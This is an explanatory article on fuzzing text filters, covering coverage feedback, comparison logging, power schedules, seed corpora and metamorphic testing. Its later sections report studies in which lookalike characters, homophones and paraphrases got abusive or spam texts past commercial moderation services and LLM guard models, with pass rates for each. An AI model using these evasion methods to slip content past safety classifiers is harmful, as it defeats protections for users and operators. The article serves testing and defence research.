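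The toy filter needs no extra blocks. Blocks C, D, E and F can each be reached only from B, so counting how often C runs is the same as counting the jumps from B to C. Block D does nothing, but without it the filter would jump straight from B back to B at every unlisted word, and the compiler would have to insert a block like D to count those jumps.

When AFL++'s developers built a program from the image library libtiff this way, its 12,071 instrumented locations had no collisions. The old method would have produced about 1,046. Programs built this way also run 10 to 25% faster than those from AFL++'s older compiler mode. A second AFL++ mode, PCGUARD, avoids collisions too. AFL++ uses these two modes by default and offers the original method only as an option. LLVM's instrumentation, which libFuzzer uses, works on the same principle. The example in LLVM's *SanitizerCoverage* gives each measured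 point in a small program its own numbered guard.

The compiler may miss some edges even when every instrumented edge has its own counter. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of aflplusplus*, AFL++ missed about 5% of edges until version 4.33c, and LLVM's own instrumentation misses 8% compared with the corrected version. The correction applies only to PCGUARD instrumentation.

Collisions also remain when the tester has only the compiled filter, without its source code. AFL++ can still measure coverage by running the program in an emulator, but it has to compute block numbers from memory addresses. It now scrambles the addresses with a hash function to spread them more evenly. If several copies of the fuzzer run in parallel, each scrambles the addresses differently, so two edges that collide in one copy probably don't collide in the others. The copies share what they find.

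### What the toy filter's counters show

The toy filter has seven edges: AB, BC, BD, CB, DB, BE and BF. Suppose the corpus starts with "hello friend", and mutation then produces the other three texts in this order:

| Text | Edges and counts | Verdict | New for the fuzzer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hello friend | AB 1, BD 2, DB 2, BF 1 | pass | everything | yes |
| hello prize | AB 1, BD 1, DB 1, BC 1, CB 1, BF 1 | pass | BC and CB; BD and DB with a count of 1 | yes |
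| prize winner | AB 1, BC 2, CB 2, BE 1 | block | BE; BC and CB with a count of 2 | yes |
| prize! winner! | AB 1, BD 2, DB 2, BF 1 | pass (a miss) | nothing | no |

By the third text, the fuzzer has found a listed word, kept the text that contains it, and reached a text that the filter blocks. The fuzzer discards the fourth text because it has the same hit counts as "hello friend".

By this point the corpus has covered all six blocks and all seven edges. SRLabs advises testers to measure coverage separately after a campaign, because the fuzzer's table guides the search but doesn't list the lines of code that the inputs reached. That measurement would show 100% coverage for the toy filter, but the filter would still miss every scam that puts an exclamation mark after each listed word.

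After the third text, only new hit counts can add texts to the corpus. With messages of up to 255 words, the fuzzer can collect at most 17 texts, however long it runs: an empty one, eight that together cover every bucket for the number of unlisted words, and eight that do the same for listed words. Without the buckets, it would stop at four. The split is similar in real programs, where the corpus usually grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs, 70 to 90% of them added because of a changed hit count.

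For a text filter, hit counts mostly reflect length. A text with three unlisted words counts as new if the corpus has had only shorter ones. The fuzzer might therefore add "prize! winner! today" to the corpus, but only because the text has three words, and "see you tomorrow" would be added for the same reason.

A more detailed record of the path doesn't solve the problem. AFL++ offers N-gram coverage, which counts sequences of 2 to 16 blocks rather than single jumps. In tests by Fioraldi and colleagues, sequences of four worked particularly well on the XML library libxml2. With sequences of three, the fuzzer could distinguish "hello prize" from "prize hello", which have the same edges and counts. But "hello friend" and "prize! winner!" run the same blocks in the same order, so no measure of executed blocks can separate them.

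Coverage can reflect a feature of the text only if the code branches on it. Suppose a developer added a block that ran whenever a word contained punctuation, perhaps to write a line to a log. The scam message "prize! winner!" would then take a new edge, and the fuzzer would keep it. But if the fuzzer had already tried "hello! friend!", which takes the same edges, it would again discard the scam message.

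A miss often follows a path that the fuzzer has already covered, so the fuzzer has to apply its oracle to every mutant, including the ones it doesn't keep. Coverage still helps indirectly. It added "prize winner" to the corpus, and the miss differs from that input by only two exclamation marks. A neural classifier has few branches that depend on the words, so the fuzzer needs measures other than code coverage to get even this indirect help.

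### Finding an exact word

The toy filter's trace doesn't show how hard it is to get from "hello friend" to "hello prize". A fuzzer without a dictionary has to write a particular five-letter word, and five random lower-case letters have one chance in 26^5, or about 11.9 million, of matching it. At 500 runs a second, the search would take six and a half hours on average.

If the fuzzer gets a signal for each correct letter, as in libFuzzer's "HI!" example, finding a five-letter word such as "prize" would take about 5 × 26 = 130 tries. If each mutation also has to pick the right position, the average rises to 650 tries, which still takes little more than a second. Ordinary coverage doesn't provide this signal when the program compares the whole word in one step, because "prizx" and "qwert" then take the same branch. Fuzzers have several ways to get the signal in that case.

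A technique called LAF-Intel splits each long comparison in a program into a chain of single-byte comparisons during compilation. Every correct letter then leads to a new block, which the ordinary edge counters record. For text, the original version works only if one of the two strings is written in the source code, so it suits a keyword built into the program but not a list that a filter loads from a file when it starts.

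LibFuzzer's value profile measures how close the two values in a comparison are, without splitting the comparison. According to LLVM, the program calls a small function at every comparison to count the bits that differ between the two values. If the fuzzer has not yet recorded that count for that comparison, it treats the count as new coverage.

For example, suppose a filter compares the first letter of "hello" with the "p" of "prize". In binary, h is 1101000 and p is 1110000, so they differ in two bits. A mutant with an x (1111000) differs from p in only one bit, so the fuzzer keeps it. Flipping that bit then turns the x into a p. The number of differing bits has little to do with alphabetical order. The letter o comes directly before p but differs from it in five bits.

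The value profile has drawbacks, and libFuzzer leaves it off by default. It can make each run up to twice as slow and multiply the size of the corpus. Two 32-bit values can differ in 0 to 32 bits, so a single comparison can add up to 33 inputs to the corpus. Fioraldi and colleagues report that the value profile makes libFuzzer less effective than its normal mode on some targets. The profile also identifies a comparison only by the last 12 bits of its memory address, so comparisons in a large program can share a record, much as edges do in AFL's table.

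AFL++'s comparison logging, CmpLog, reads the answer directly. It records the two values of each comparison in memory that the fuzzer shares with the program, as AFL++'s *CmpLog instrumentation* describes. A method from an earlier fuzzer, RedQueen, then uses the values to change the input. With "hello friend", this would work as follows:

1. The fuzzer replaces as many letters as it can with random ones without changing the coverage. The result might be "qzvkt wmrbxo".
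2. It runs this text with logging on. The log shows that the filter compared "qzvkt" with "prize" and with "winner".
3. It looks for "qzvkt" in the text, finds it at the beginning and writes "prize" over it.
4. It runs "prize wmrbxo", which takes the edge from B to C, and keeps it.

The random letters in step 1 make it easier to locate a value in the text. In the original "to be or not to be", a logged "to" could come from either of two places. AFL++ also checks that the replacement doesn't slow the program to less than half its speed, which can happen when a field such as a length gets a random value.

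The method works only if the compared value appears in the input in the same form. Filters often normalise the text first, which breaks this condition. If the message contains "HELLO" and the filter converts it to lower case, the log shows "hello", which a plain search of the message won't find. AFL++ can undo some conversions. Since version 4.08c it has had an option for base64, which e-mail programs often use to encode message text and attachments.

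How much comparison logging helps depends on the program. Fioraldi and colleagues ran AFL++ in six set-ups on FuzzBench, about 20 times each. On libpcap, a library that reads network traffic, only the set-ups with RedQueen got far into the code. On libxml2, RedQueen made almost no difference.

All these methods depend on a direct comparison between the text and the word. Many filters look words up in a hash table instead. The program computes a number from all the letters of a word, goes to the place in the table with that number, and checks whether it is occupied. A good hash function scatters similar words, so "prizx" and "prize" lead to unrelated places, and getting four of the five letters right gives no more information than getting none right. Counting the bits that differ between two hashes doesn't help either, because words with similar hashes don't have similar spellings.

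The search may still succeed indirectly, because many hash tables store the word itself and compare it with the input whenever the slot is occupied, to rule out a hash collision. In a table with 1,024 slots and one keyword, about one random word in 1,024 leads to the occupied slot, and the keyword then appears in full in the log. If the table stores only hashes, the log can't contain the keyword, and the tester has to supply the list as a dictionary. Matchers that compile all their patterns into one table similarly hide partial progress.

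Even at its best, comparison feedback guides the fuzzer toward words already on the filter's list. This helps the fuzzer reach rules that fire only on rare words and find harmless texts that trigger those rules. It doesn't help it find the unlisted spellings and phrasings that the filter misses.

### How much the feedback is worth

Zalewski measured the value of each kind of feedback on GNU patch, a program that reads a list of changes (a diff) and applies them to a file. Diffs are text and come in several formats, including RCS and context diffs. He gave the fuzzer a dummy text file that was not a diff and changed only the rule for keeping inputs. AFL++ still publishes the results:

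| Rule for keeping inputs | Blocks reached | Edges reached | Best input the fuzzer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| (starting file only) | 156 | 163 | – |
| None, one round | 182 | 205 | first 2 bytes of an RCS diff |
| None, long run | 228 | 265 | first 4 bytes of a context diff |
| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 | almost valid RCS diff |
| New edges | 1,452 | 2,070 | context diff with one group of changes |
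| New edges and hit counts | 1,765 | 2,597 | context diff with four groups of changes |

The long blind run had about as many cycles as the guided ones, so lack of time doesn't explain its poor result. The number of edges covered more than quadrupled when the fuzzer kept inputs that reached new blocks. Counting edges instead of blocks added another 83%, and hit counts added 25% to that. The last column shows why hit counts help with this program. Each group of changes in a diff makes patch run the same code again, so a file with four groups differs from a file with one mainly in its counts.

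In a second experiment Zalewski switched off the random mutations and left only simple ones, such as flipping each bit in turn. Because these can't change the length of a file, he started from a valid diff. This file alone reached 717 edges. Blind fuzzing raised the number to 1,409, block coverage to 1,649, edge coverage to 1,734 and the full method to 2,040. The methods ranked in the same order as in the first experiment, but blind fuzzing reached 69% as many edges as the full method, up from 10%. Edge coverage reached only 5% more edges than block coverage.

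Someone testing a filter can usually start from thousands of real messages, which is closer to the second experiment. The first table probably overstates how much they would gain from feedback.

Both experiments are old and use a single program, and each session was a single pass through the stored inputs. Fuzzing results vary from run to run, which is why Fioraldi and colleagues reported medians over about 20 runs. Zalewski measured mainly how much code the inputs reached. The only difference in bugs was one crash in the second experiment, which the full method found and the others didn't. Neither experiment included anything like a wrong verdict for the fuzzer to find.

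More recent evidence suggests that most of the gains came early. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) used 645,000 processor-hours to measure how AFL++ has improved. Some techniques helped on their own, but overall progress in reaching new code had largely stalled. The same was true of two other fuzzers, LibAFL and Fuzzilli. The review also examined 60 papers that extended AFL or AFL++ and found that few of their ideas had been added to AFL++, mainly because the results were hard to reproduce, the code depended on complicated outside software, or the practical benefit was small.

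## How inputs enter the seed corpus and get reused

A mutant that reaches a new edge or hit-count bucket joins the corpus, which AFL calls the queue. The fuzzer divides its running time among up to several thousand stored inputs, and how it does so strongly affects how fast it makes progress.

### From mutant to parent

As soon as AFL stores a mutant, it runs the mutant several more times. This calibration measures the average running time and checks whether the input causes the same coverage every time. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* calls this consistency "stability", and most targets reach 100%.

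AFL trims the mutant before fuzzing it for the first time. It deletes one block of bytes at a time, runs the shortened input, and keeps the deletion if a checksum of the coverage table stays the same. According to AFL++, this removes 5 to 20% of a file on average. Short inputs run faster, and a random change to a short input is more likely to hit a part that matters. Trimming also counteracts mutations such as block duplication, which would otherwise keep lengthening the files.

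Trimming can remove the context a tester needs to judge a text filter's verdict. The toy filter blocks "The prize goes to the winner of today's race", which is a clear false alarm. The sentence has two listed and seven unlisted words. Because counts of 4 to 7 share a bucket, trimming could reduce it to "prize goes to the winner of" without changing the checksum. The filter blocks this fragment too, but a tester can no longer tell whether it should. Testers who want to judge verdicts should therefore keep the untrimmed text or turn off trimming in AFL++.

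A separate tool, afl-tmin, shortens a single file more thoroughly. It also replaces characters with the digit 0 wherever the program still takes the same path. It might reduce the sentence about the race to "prize 0 0 0 winner 0", which shows that the filter reacted to "prize" and "winner".

### Why the queue only grows

AFL adds new finds to the queue and keeps the old ones, even if a new input covers everything an old one did. In Zalewski's tests, the alternative of evolving a single input towards maximum coverage was hardly better than blind fuzzing.

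In the toy filter, "hello prize" takes six of the seven edges, and "prize winner" takes only four. A fuzzer that kept only the text with the most coverage would discard "prize winner", the only one of the two that the filter blocks. No single text could replace both, because every run ends in either "block" or "pass". Real formats also have many mutually exclusive features. For example, the body of a web request can be JSON or a web form, but not both.

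LibFuzzer replaces an input only with a smaller one that triggers the same features, its general term for edges, counts and similar signals. In the "HI!" example run in LLVM's manual, one such replacement reduced the total corpus size from 10 bytes to 9.

AFL mutates the inputs it has saved, so an input can be many generations removed from the tester's original files. AFL++ displays the depth of the longest chain as "levels", with the original files at level 1 and inputs mutated directly from them at level 2. This number is a rough measure of progress when fuzzing a parser, but for a text filter a high number also suggests that many texts may have drifted far from the meaning of the original messages.

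### The favoured set

A queue that only grows soon contains many inputs that cover the same code. AFL therefore picks a small set of favoured entries that together cover every edge seen so far. Among the entries that cover each edge, it first chooses the one with the lowest product of running time and size. It then goes through the edges one by one. If no favoured entry covers the edge yet, AFL adds that edge's chosen entry to the set and marks all the edges on the entry's path as covered.

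Suppose the queue for the toy filter contains "hello friend", "hello prize" and "prize winner", and all three take equally long to run. "hello prize" is one byte shorter than the others, so the fuzzer selects it for the six edges on its path. It selects "prize winner" for the edge to "block". The favoured set therefore contains these two inputs but not "hello friend".

The favoured set is usually 5 to 10 times smaller than the queue, although the status screen in AFL++'s documentation shows a campaign where 879 of 2,095 entries, or 42%, are favoured. The others stay in the queue, but AFL usually skips them. For a queue of 2,000 entries with 300 favoured ones, the odds work out like this:

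| Situation | Chance that AFL skips a non-favoured entry | Entries fuzzed per pass, out of 1,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Some favoured entries have not had a turn yet | 99% | 17 |
| All favoured entries have had a turn, and so has this entry | 95% | 85 |
| All favoured entries have had a turn, but this entry has not | 75% | 425 |

AFL++ now draws entries at random with weights, and goes through the queue in order only if the tester asks for it.

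The preference for small, fast inputs works well for finding crashes. When the target is a filter, though, a fragment such as "prize winner" displaces a complete, realistic scam message that covers the same edges. The fuzzer then spends most of its time mutating text that no scammer would send.

### Power schedules

After picking a parent, the fuzzer sets the number of mutants to make from it, called the parent's energy. The rule for setting the energy is the power schedule. AFL bases the energy on the parent's running time, coverage and age, and assigns about the same amount each time that parent is picked. It often makes 80,000 mutants per turn, which takes about a minute.

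Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, observed that most mutants take the same few paths. As an illustration, they suppose that 90% of the mutants of a valid image, and 99.999% of the mutants of an invalid one, take the path that rejects invalid images. Invalid images keep entering the queue, and AFL spends about a minute on each, making tens of thousands of inputs that the program immediately rejects. Text filters have similar paths, such as the one for broken character encodings.

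"Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain" models fuzzing as a random walk between paths, in which each parent has a certain probability of producing a mutant that takes a particular other path. If one in 5,000 mutants of a message triggers a rule that no text has triggered before, the fuzzer needs 5,000 mutants on average to find it, but it can't know this number in advance. The 80,000 mutants that AFL makes each time it picks the message would be 16 times as many as that. A fuzzer that makes 100 mutants the first time and doubles the number each time after that passes 5,000 in the sixth round, which brings the total to 6,300.

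Their tool, AFLFast, combines this doubling with a penalty for common paths:

```
energy = base × 2^s / f,   up to a fixed maximum
```

Here s is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen this parent, and f is the number of inputs so far that have followed the parent's path. The base is derived from the energy AFL would have assigned. With a base of 100, the formula gives these values before rounding and before the maximum applies:

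| | Path seen 8 times | Path seen 8,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen 3 times before | 100 | 0.1 |
| Chosen 10 times before | 12,800 | 12.8 |

A parent on a common path gets almost no energy at first, but the doubling eventually raises it. Mutants that stay on their parent's path also count towards f, so a parent whose mutants rarely leave its path gets less energy.

AFLFast also reorders each pass through the queue so that parents on rare paths and parents chosen few times so far come first.

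Böhme and colleagues compared AFLFast with AFL on GNU binutils, a set of tools for handling program files. AFLFast found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities. AFL missed three of them in eight runs of 24 hours each and took about seven times as long to find the other six. AFLFast also reported at least ten times as many unique crashes, but AFL counts a crash as unique if its coverage is new, so one bug can account for many. Böhme and colleagues argue that AFL would find the same bugs if it ran long enough, because the two tools use the same mutations. AFL++ adopted AFLFast's schedule as "fast", which was the default in version 3.01a.

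On a text filter, a miss takes the same path as ordinary harmless messages. This is usually the most common path, so AFLFast's formula would give the miss few mutants even if it entered the queue. The formula gives more mutants to blocked texts such as "prize winner", whose path stays rare because random changes seldom produce a text with two listed words. Many misses are only a few changes away from a blocked text, so mutating blocked texts is probably a useful way to find misses, although AFLFast was not designed for this purpose.

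*State Space Search in Fuzzing* (Herrera, 2024) describes CollAFL, a fuzzer that can prioritize inputs whose paths pass many branches that no input has taken. In a filter with 500 rules, a readable message passes hundreds of these branches, one for each rule that has never matched, while a message that the decoder rejects passes hardly any.

### Scheduling by information

LibFuzzer's schedule, Entropic, looks at what a parent's mutants have done so far. Böhme, Manès and Cha (2020), in *Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency*, treat fuzzing as a way of learning what a program can do, and they measure how much each run teaches with Shannon's entropy:

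```
H = −(p1 × ln p1 + p2 × ln p2 + ... )
```

Each p is the probability of one outcome. For example, if a quarter of the balls in an urn are black and the rest are white, H is 0.56. With equal numbers of both, H rises to 0.69 because each draw is harder to predict. If half the balls are one colour and a quarter are each of two others, H is 1.04.

For a parent input, the colours are the features that its mutants exercise. A run usually exercises many features, so their probabilities add up to more than 1, and Entropic divides each by the sum. In practice, it estimates p for a feature by counting how often the parent's mutants have exercised it and dividing by the total count for all features. The resulting H is the parent's energy. In libFuzzer, energy determines how likely the fuzzer is to choose a parent next, whereas in AFLFast it sets the number of mutants per turn.

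Suppose two messages have had 100 mutants each, and each mutant shows exactly one behaviour. The first message's mutants split 98 to 2 between two behaviours, which gives an entropy of 0.10. The second message's mutants split 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four behaviours, which gives an entropy of 1.28. LibFuzzer would choose the second message about 13 times as often.

The plain formula would never select a new input, because an input without mutants has no counts and therefore zero entropy. LibFuzzer therefore adds 1 to every count, including those for features that the parent's mutants have not reached yet. It also concentrates on features that are rare in the whole campaign, meaning those seen fewer than 255 times, and always tracks at least the 100 rarest. These two limits appear in its startup message, "entropic power schedule (0xFF, 100)".

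Fraser, a computer scientist at the University of Passau, points out that fuzzers had usually preferred recently added inputs, assuming that more undiscovered behaviour lay near them. Entropic replaces this assumption with a measurement. Its developers reported in *Entropic*, the note that accompanied their code, that it reached the same coverage in less than half the time for most programs in Google's Fuzzer Test Suite. It also usually found the same errors much faster and in more runs. A larger experiment on more than 250 open-source programs confirmed that it was substantially more efficient. According to the 2023 edition of the paper, for which Fraser wrote the introduction, Entropic is now libFuzzer's default and runs on the largest fuzzing platforms at Google and Microsoft.

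None of these programs was a text classifier. A neural classifier's code coverage hardly depends on the words in the input, so all inputs would get similar energies.

### The starting corpus

A schedule can only distribute effort among the inputs the fuzzer has. Herrera tested the effect of the starting files by fuzzing readelf, a tool that displays the contents of Linux program files. Starting from one uninformative text file, AFLFast reached less than 1% of the code in ten hours. Starting from one valid program file, it reached about 38%. Using 366 varied program files made no difference to AFLFast's coverage, but it raised that of AFL++ to about 60%.

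Testers often have too many files. The largest collection Herrera found in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, had 62,726 files and belonged to Suricata, a program that checks network traffic against rules much as a firewall does. Deleting exact duplicates left 31,234, and a tool that removes files with redundant coverage left 145.

AFL's afl-cmin tool picks the smallest file that reaches each combination of edge and hit-count bucket, then builds a small collection that still covers every combination. LibFuzzer's merge function works similarly, sorting files by size and adding a file only if it brings a new feature. Unlike AFL's favoured set, these tools leave redundant files out of the new collection altogether. Neither finds the smallest possible collection, because the underlying problem (minimum set cover) is computationally hard in general. Herrera's tool, OptiMin,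 used a specialised solver to find exact solutions in an average of 141 seconds, against 25 minutes for afl-cmin's approximations. OptiMin's collections were about nine times smaller, mainly because it ignores hit counts.

Herrera then compared different starting collections in experiments that took 33 processor-years, with 30 runs of 18 hours for each set-up. One of the targets was re2, Google's library for regular expressions, which many text filters could use. These are the results for AFL, counting a run that never found the bug as 18 hours:

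| Starting collection for re2 | Files | Code covered | Average hours until AFL found the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything collected from the web | 4,520 | 59.0% | 16.2 |
| One empty file | 1 | 59.3% | 17.7 |
| Minimised with afl-cmin | 155 | 59.1% | 11.9 |
| Minimised with OptiMin | 55 | 59.1% | 12.2 |

Coverage was practically the same in all four cases, but AFL found the bug several hours earlier with the minimised collections. The choice of minimisation tool made no significant difference on this target or the others.

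Large seed collections do the most harm when the target is slow. The full collection for guetzli, an image compressor, had 120,000 files, and AFL managed only 0.84 runs a second. Running each file once would have taken about 40 hours, so the 18-hour runs ended before AFL had mutated anything. Starting from an empty file reached about half as much code on average as starting from the other collections, and it missed the most bugs. But it was the fastest, or tied for the fastest, on 21 of the 41 bugs it found. Herrera recommends adding a run with an empty file to catch shallow bugs quickly.

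### Seeds for a filter

LLVM advises testers to start with a varied collection of valid and invalid inputs. For a filter, the inputs should also vary in language and in the verdicts and scores they receive.

The seed corpus should contain both texts that the filter blocks and texts that it passes. Mutating a correctly blocked text can lead to a miss, and mutating a harmless text that passes can lead to a false alarm. If a fuzzer starts with only harmless texts, it first has to construct one that the filter would block, which is slow if the filter compares whole words.

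Texts that score close to the threshold are especially useful as seeds. At SpamAssassin's default threshold of 5.0, a single change that disables a 0.5-point rule reverses the verdict on a message with 5.2 points, but a change would have to disable many rules to do the same to a message with 25 points. Operators can usually sort their logs by score to find borderline cases.

The seed corpus should also include past incidents, both spam that users reported and legitimate messages that they had to rescue. Seeds of this kind helped in Herrera's tests on Magma, a collection of programs with known bugs. The seed files supplied with Magma led to 21 of the 25 bugs that any set-up found, more than any other corpus. This was partly because they included test files for three old bugs in PHP's image code, which triggered those bugs without any mutation. A tester should therefore not count a known incident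 as a discovery when the fuzzer only replays it.

Texts in different languages reach different parts of the filter. A German message tests how the filter handles "ü" in different encodings. Japanese is normally written without spaces, so a filter that splits only at spaces, like the toy filter, treats a whole sentence as one word and can't match any keyword on its list.

Minimising such a collection by coverage would remove most of the languages, borderline cases and past incidents it was built to include. Herrera compares corpus minimisation to lossy compression, because it can discard program states that don't show up in the coverage. Two texts cover all seven edges of the toy filter, so OptiMin would reduce 10,000 carefully chosen messages to two. afl-cmin, which also considers hit counts, would keep only a handful more.

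A tester can instead delete exact duplicates, cut very long messages, and then minimise each group separately, such as blocked German messages, keeping a minimum number of seeds from each. The right corpus size depends on the target's speed. A keyword filter might process 10,000 seeds in one second, but a neural classifier that needs 100 milliseconds per message would take about 17 minutes. If the fuzzer also spent a minute on mutants of each seed, as AFL often does, one pass through the 10,000 seeds would take about a week.

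### Input shadowing

Even with a good starting corpus, the rule for keeping inputs discards texts that would have made good parents. Suppose the corpus for the toy filter contains "hello prize", and mutation produces "prixe winner". Both have one unlisted word followed by one listed word, so they take the same path, and the fuzzer discards the new text. But "prixe winner" is one flipped bit away from "prize winner", which the filter blocks. To reach a blocked text from "hello prize", the fuzzer has to turn "hello" into a listed word.

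A fuzzer that uses *novelty search* keeps only inputs that reach something new, so it discards any input with the same coverage as an earlier one, however promising the later input is. *Novelty Not Found* (2025) calls this side effect input shadowing. Chance decides which input arrives first. In the study, several runs on the same program covered much the same code but differed in how often they executed each part of it, so each run had concentrated on a different region of the possible inputs.

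As a remedy, the study tested restarting the fuzzer from time to time, which clears its history and gives other inputs the chance to come first. On 15 programs, restarts raised average coverage and helped the fuzzer find more bugs and trigger them more reliably. Schiller (2026), whose doctoral thesis includes this work, concludes that small practical changes like this one can outperform increasingly complex algorithms.

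The experiments measured coverage and bugs, not wrong verdicts, but shadowing should be worse in text filters than in most programs because so many different messages share a path. A fuzzer quickly exhausts the coverage of a small keyword filter, so restarting it for ten one-hour runs, each with a different selection of seeds, loses little compared with one ten-hour run. It is better to keep the ten corpora separate, because merging them by coverage would keep only one text for each feature and discard the shadowed texts that the restarts found.

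## How to tell that a filter gave the wrong verdict

A fuzzer reports only the faults that its oracle detects. Crashes and memory errors look much the same in every program, but a filter's wrong verdict has the same form as a correct one.

### Faults that need no judgement

A crash is a fault whatever the text meant, and the operating system reports it to the fuzzer. Many memory errors don't cause a crash, though. A filter that reads one byte past the end of a message usually keeps running, because that byte also belongs to the program. Testers find such errors with sanitizers, which are compiler options that add checks to the program. AddressSanitizer puts forbidden zones around blocks of memory and stops the program if it touches one. MemorySanitizer stops the program when a decision depends on memory that the program never filled.

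Sanitizers can also expose the cause of a wrong verdict. The toy prize-scam filter starts by setting its score to 0. If the developer had forgotten this step, the score would start at whatever number was in memory, and the filter might block "good morning" on one run and pass it on the next. The program wouldn't crash on its own, but MemorySanitizer would stop it at the line that compares the score with the threshold.

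Time limits need no judgement either, and the tester can take the limit from the system around the filter. If a mail server waits five seconds for a verdict and then delivers the message unchecked, a five-second limit catches texts that would get through because the filter took too long.

Testers can add their own checks for properties that should hold for every text. For example, a filter should return "block" whenever the score reaches the threshold, and give the same verdict each time it receives the same text.

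The toy filter would pass all these checks and still let "winner! prize!" through, because its code runs as written. To call the verdict wrong, a tester needs information about the text that the filter lacks. Researchers call this the oracle problem. Testers have four partial solutions: comparing related texts, comparing two programs, running the text against a copy of the protected system, and asking a judge.

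### Rewrites that should keep the verdict

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's outputs for related inputs should fit together. For a function that squares numbers, one such rule is that x and −x give the same result, which a tester can check without knowing the square of x. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs. For a filter f and two texts, it could be:

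```
if    x2 is a rewording of x1      (input relation)
then  f(x2) = f(x1)                (output relation)
```

The oracle reports a violation if the first line holds and the second does not. The toy filter blocks "Winner claim prize" but passes "Winner! claim prize!", so the oracle reports a violation without needing a label for either text.

A violation shows that at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, but not which one. The toy filter also blocks "prize for winner" and passes "prize! for winner!". If the text comes from a school newsletter, the filter was right to pass the variant, and blocking the seed was a false alarm. The tester needs to know the right verdict for the seed to tell a false alarm from a missed detection.

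Other relations predict a change in the verdict. If a tester deletes the sentences that make a message malicious, the filter should stop blocking it, and a continued block is a false alarm. A relation can also specify which way a score may move. For example, adding an insult to a comment should not lower its toxicity score.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers, including 11 for content moderation. They tested 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using four tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. The models violated a relation in about 18% of 561,267 tests.

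They also compared the results with human-made labels. The model answered the original text wrongly in about 37% of the tests, and the relation failed in only about a quarter of these cases. In the rest, the model usually gave the same wrong answer to both versions. In another 11% of the tests, the relation failed although the original answer was right, which points to errors on the rewritten text that the labels could not reveal.

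Cho and colleagues examined 967 violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of a false report was a bad rewrite. One step that should have added a typing error turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made a question about Chile unrecognizable. Rewriting a text is rarely exact, unlike turning x into −x. Earlier studies of text software reported false-report rates between 0% and 57%.

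Some false reports came from comparing free-form answers, where "unknown" and a longer sentence with the same meaning looked different. Filters don't have this problem because they have only two verdicts.

Repeating the test doesn't remove the false reports. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violations nine times, because language models don't always give the same answer. Among the hand-checked cases, 46% of the false reports caused by a bad rewrite recurred in all ten runs, but only 21% of the real faults did. A tester who kept only the violations that recurred every time would discard most of the real faults.

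### Commercial moderation software in 2023

The best-known use of metamorphic relations on filters is *MTTM*, a tool for testing text moderation software. To learn how people disguise abusive messages, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) drew 2,000 messages from collections of tweets, text-message spam, shop reviews and Chinese insults. Three annotators classified 1,476 of them as toxic, and 121 of these as deliberately altered to get past a filter.

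The researchers derived eleven relations from the 121 messages. Six change characters, for example by substituting a lookalike from another alphabet. Four change words, for example by using an abbreviation or a word that sounds the same, and one surrounds the message with harmless sentences. Each relation requires the altered text to get the same verdict as the original. The evidence for them is uneven. Words that sound alike appeared in 36% of the altered messages, but one of the character relations is based on a single message.

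Wang and colleagues tested services from Google, Baidu and Huawei in English or Chinese. They first submitted the unchanged texts and kept only those that the service blocked. Then they altered these and counted how many got through:

| Service | Kind of text | Unchanged texts | Of these, blocked | Altered texts that passed, by kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | abuse | 1,633 | 1,306 | 19% to 84% |
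| Google | pornography | 537 | 168 | 8% to 52% |
| Baidu | abuse | 1,515 | 985 | 0% to 38% |
| Baidu | pornography | 258 | 153 | 0% to 42% |
| Baidu | spam | 1,000 | 280 | 0% to 52% |
| Huawei | abuse | 1,515 | 598 | 0% to 77% |
| Huawei | pornography | 258 | 142 | 0% to 49% |
| Huawei | spam | 1,000 | 288 | 0% to 83% |

The ranges leave out one relation that fooled none of the services. The zeros probably reflect good normalisation. For example, neither Chinese service let through any text changed only by a space inside a word. Two research models did worse than the services, with rates of up to 91%.

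A larger problem appears in the middle columns, where Baidu's service passed 720 of 1,000 unaltered spam messages. MTTM discarded them because its relations must start from a blocked text. A tester who reads only the last column would overlook most of the spam that the service passed. The method also cannot find false alarms, since every seed is a toxic text that the service blocked.

To check that the altered texts were still toxic, two annotators rated 1,100 of them from 1 to 5. The average was 4.51, and the annotators agreed closely. But the average doesn't show how many texts lost their meaning. An average of about 4.5 could come from ratings split evenly between 4 and 5, or from 88% of the texts getting a 5 and 12% a 1.

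The researchers also retrained a classifier of their own on 300 altered texts that had fooled it. Its error rates on the various kinds of alteration fell from 12–81% to 0–6%, while its accuracy on the original test set slipped from 91.5% to 91.2%. However, all 300 texts were labeled "toxic", so the classifier may have learned to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of abuse. The researchers did not test it on harmless messages with odd spelling.

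The rates in the table are nearly four years old, and the companies may have changed their software since then. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to speech. The five commercial services it tested missed between 17% and 51% of altered recordings on average.

For text, *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested guard models, a newer kind of filter that checks a chatbot's responses. A small language model paraphrased each response and then discarded any paraphrase whose meaning had changed. All six open guard models tested changed their verdicts on some of the remaining paraphrases. Depending on the model, 36% to 75% of the responses it had confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. These rates grow with the number of paraphrases per response, and round figures such as 50%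 and 75% suggest that few responses were confidently rated unsafe.

The rate was below 1% for responses that a model had confidently rated safe. But a filter can also flag harmless text as unsafe. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the models to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. This cut the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose for five of the six models. But on writing styles that the training had not included, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, two models flagged more harmless responses than before. The larger Llama Guard model changed its verdict on 10.0% of the confidently safe responses, up from 6.5%, and the larger Granite Guardian on 26.9%, up from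 18.9%.

### How a good filter produces mostly false reports

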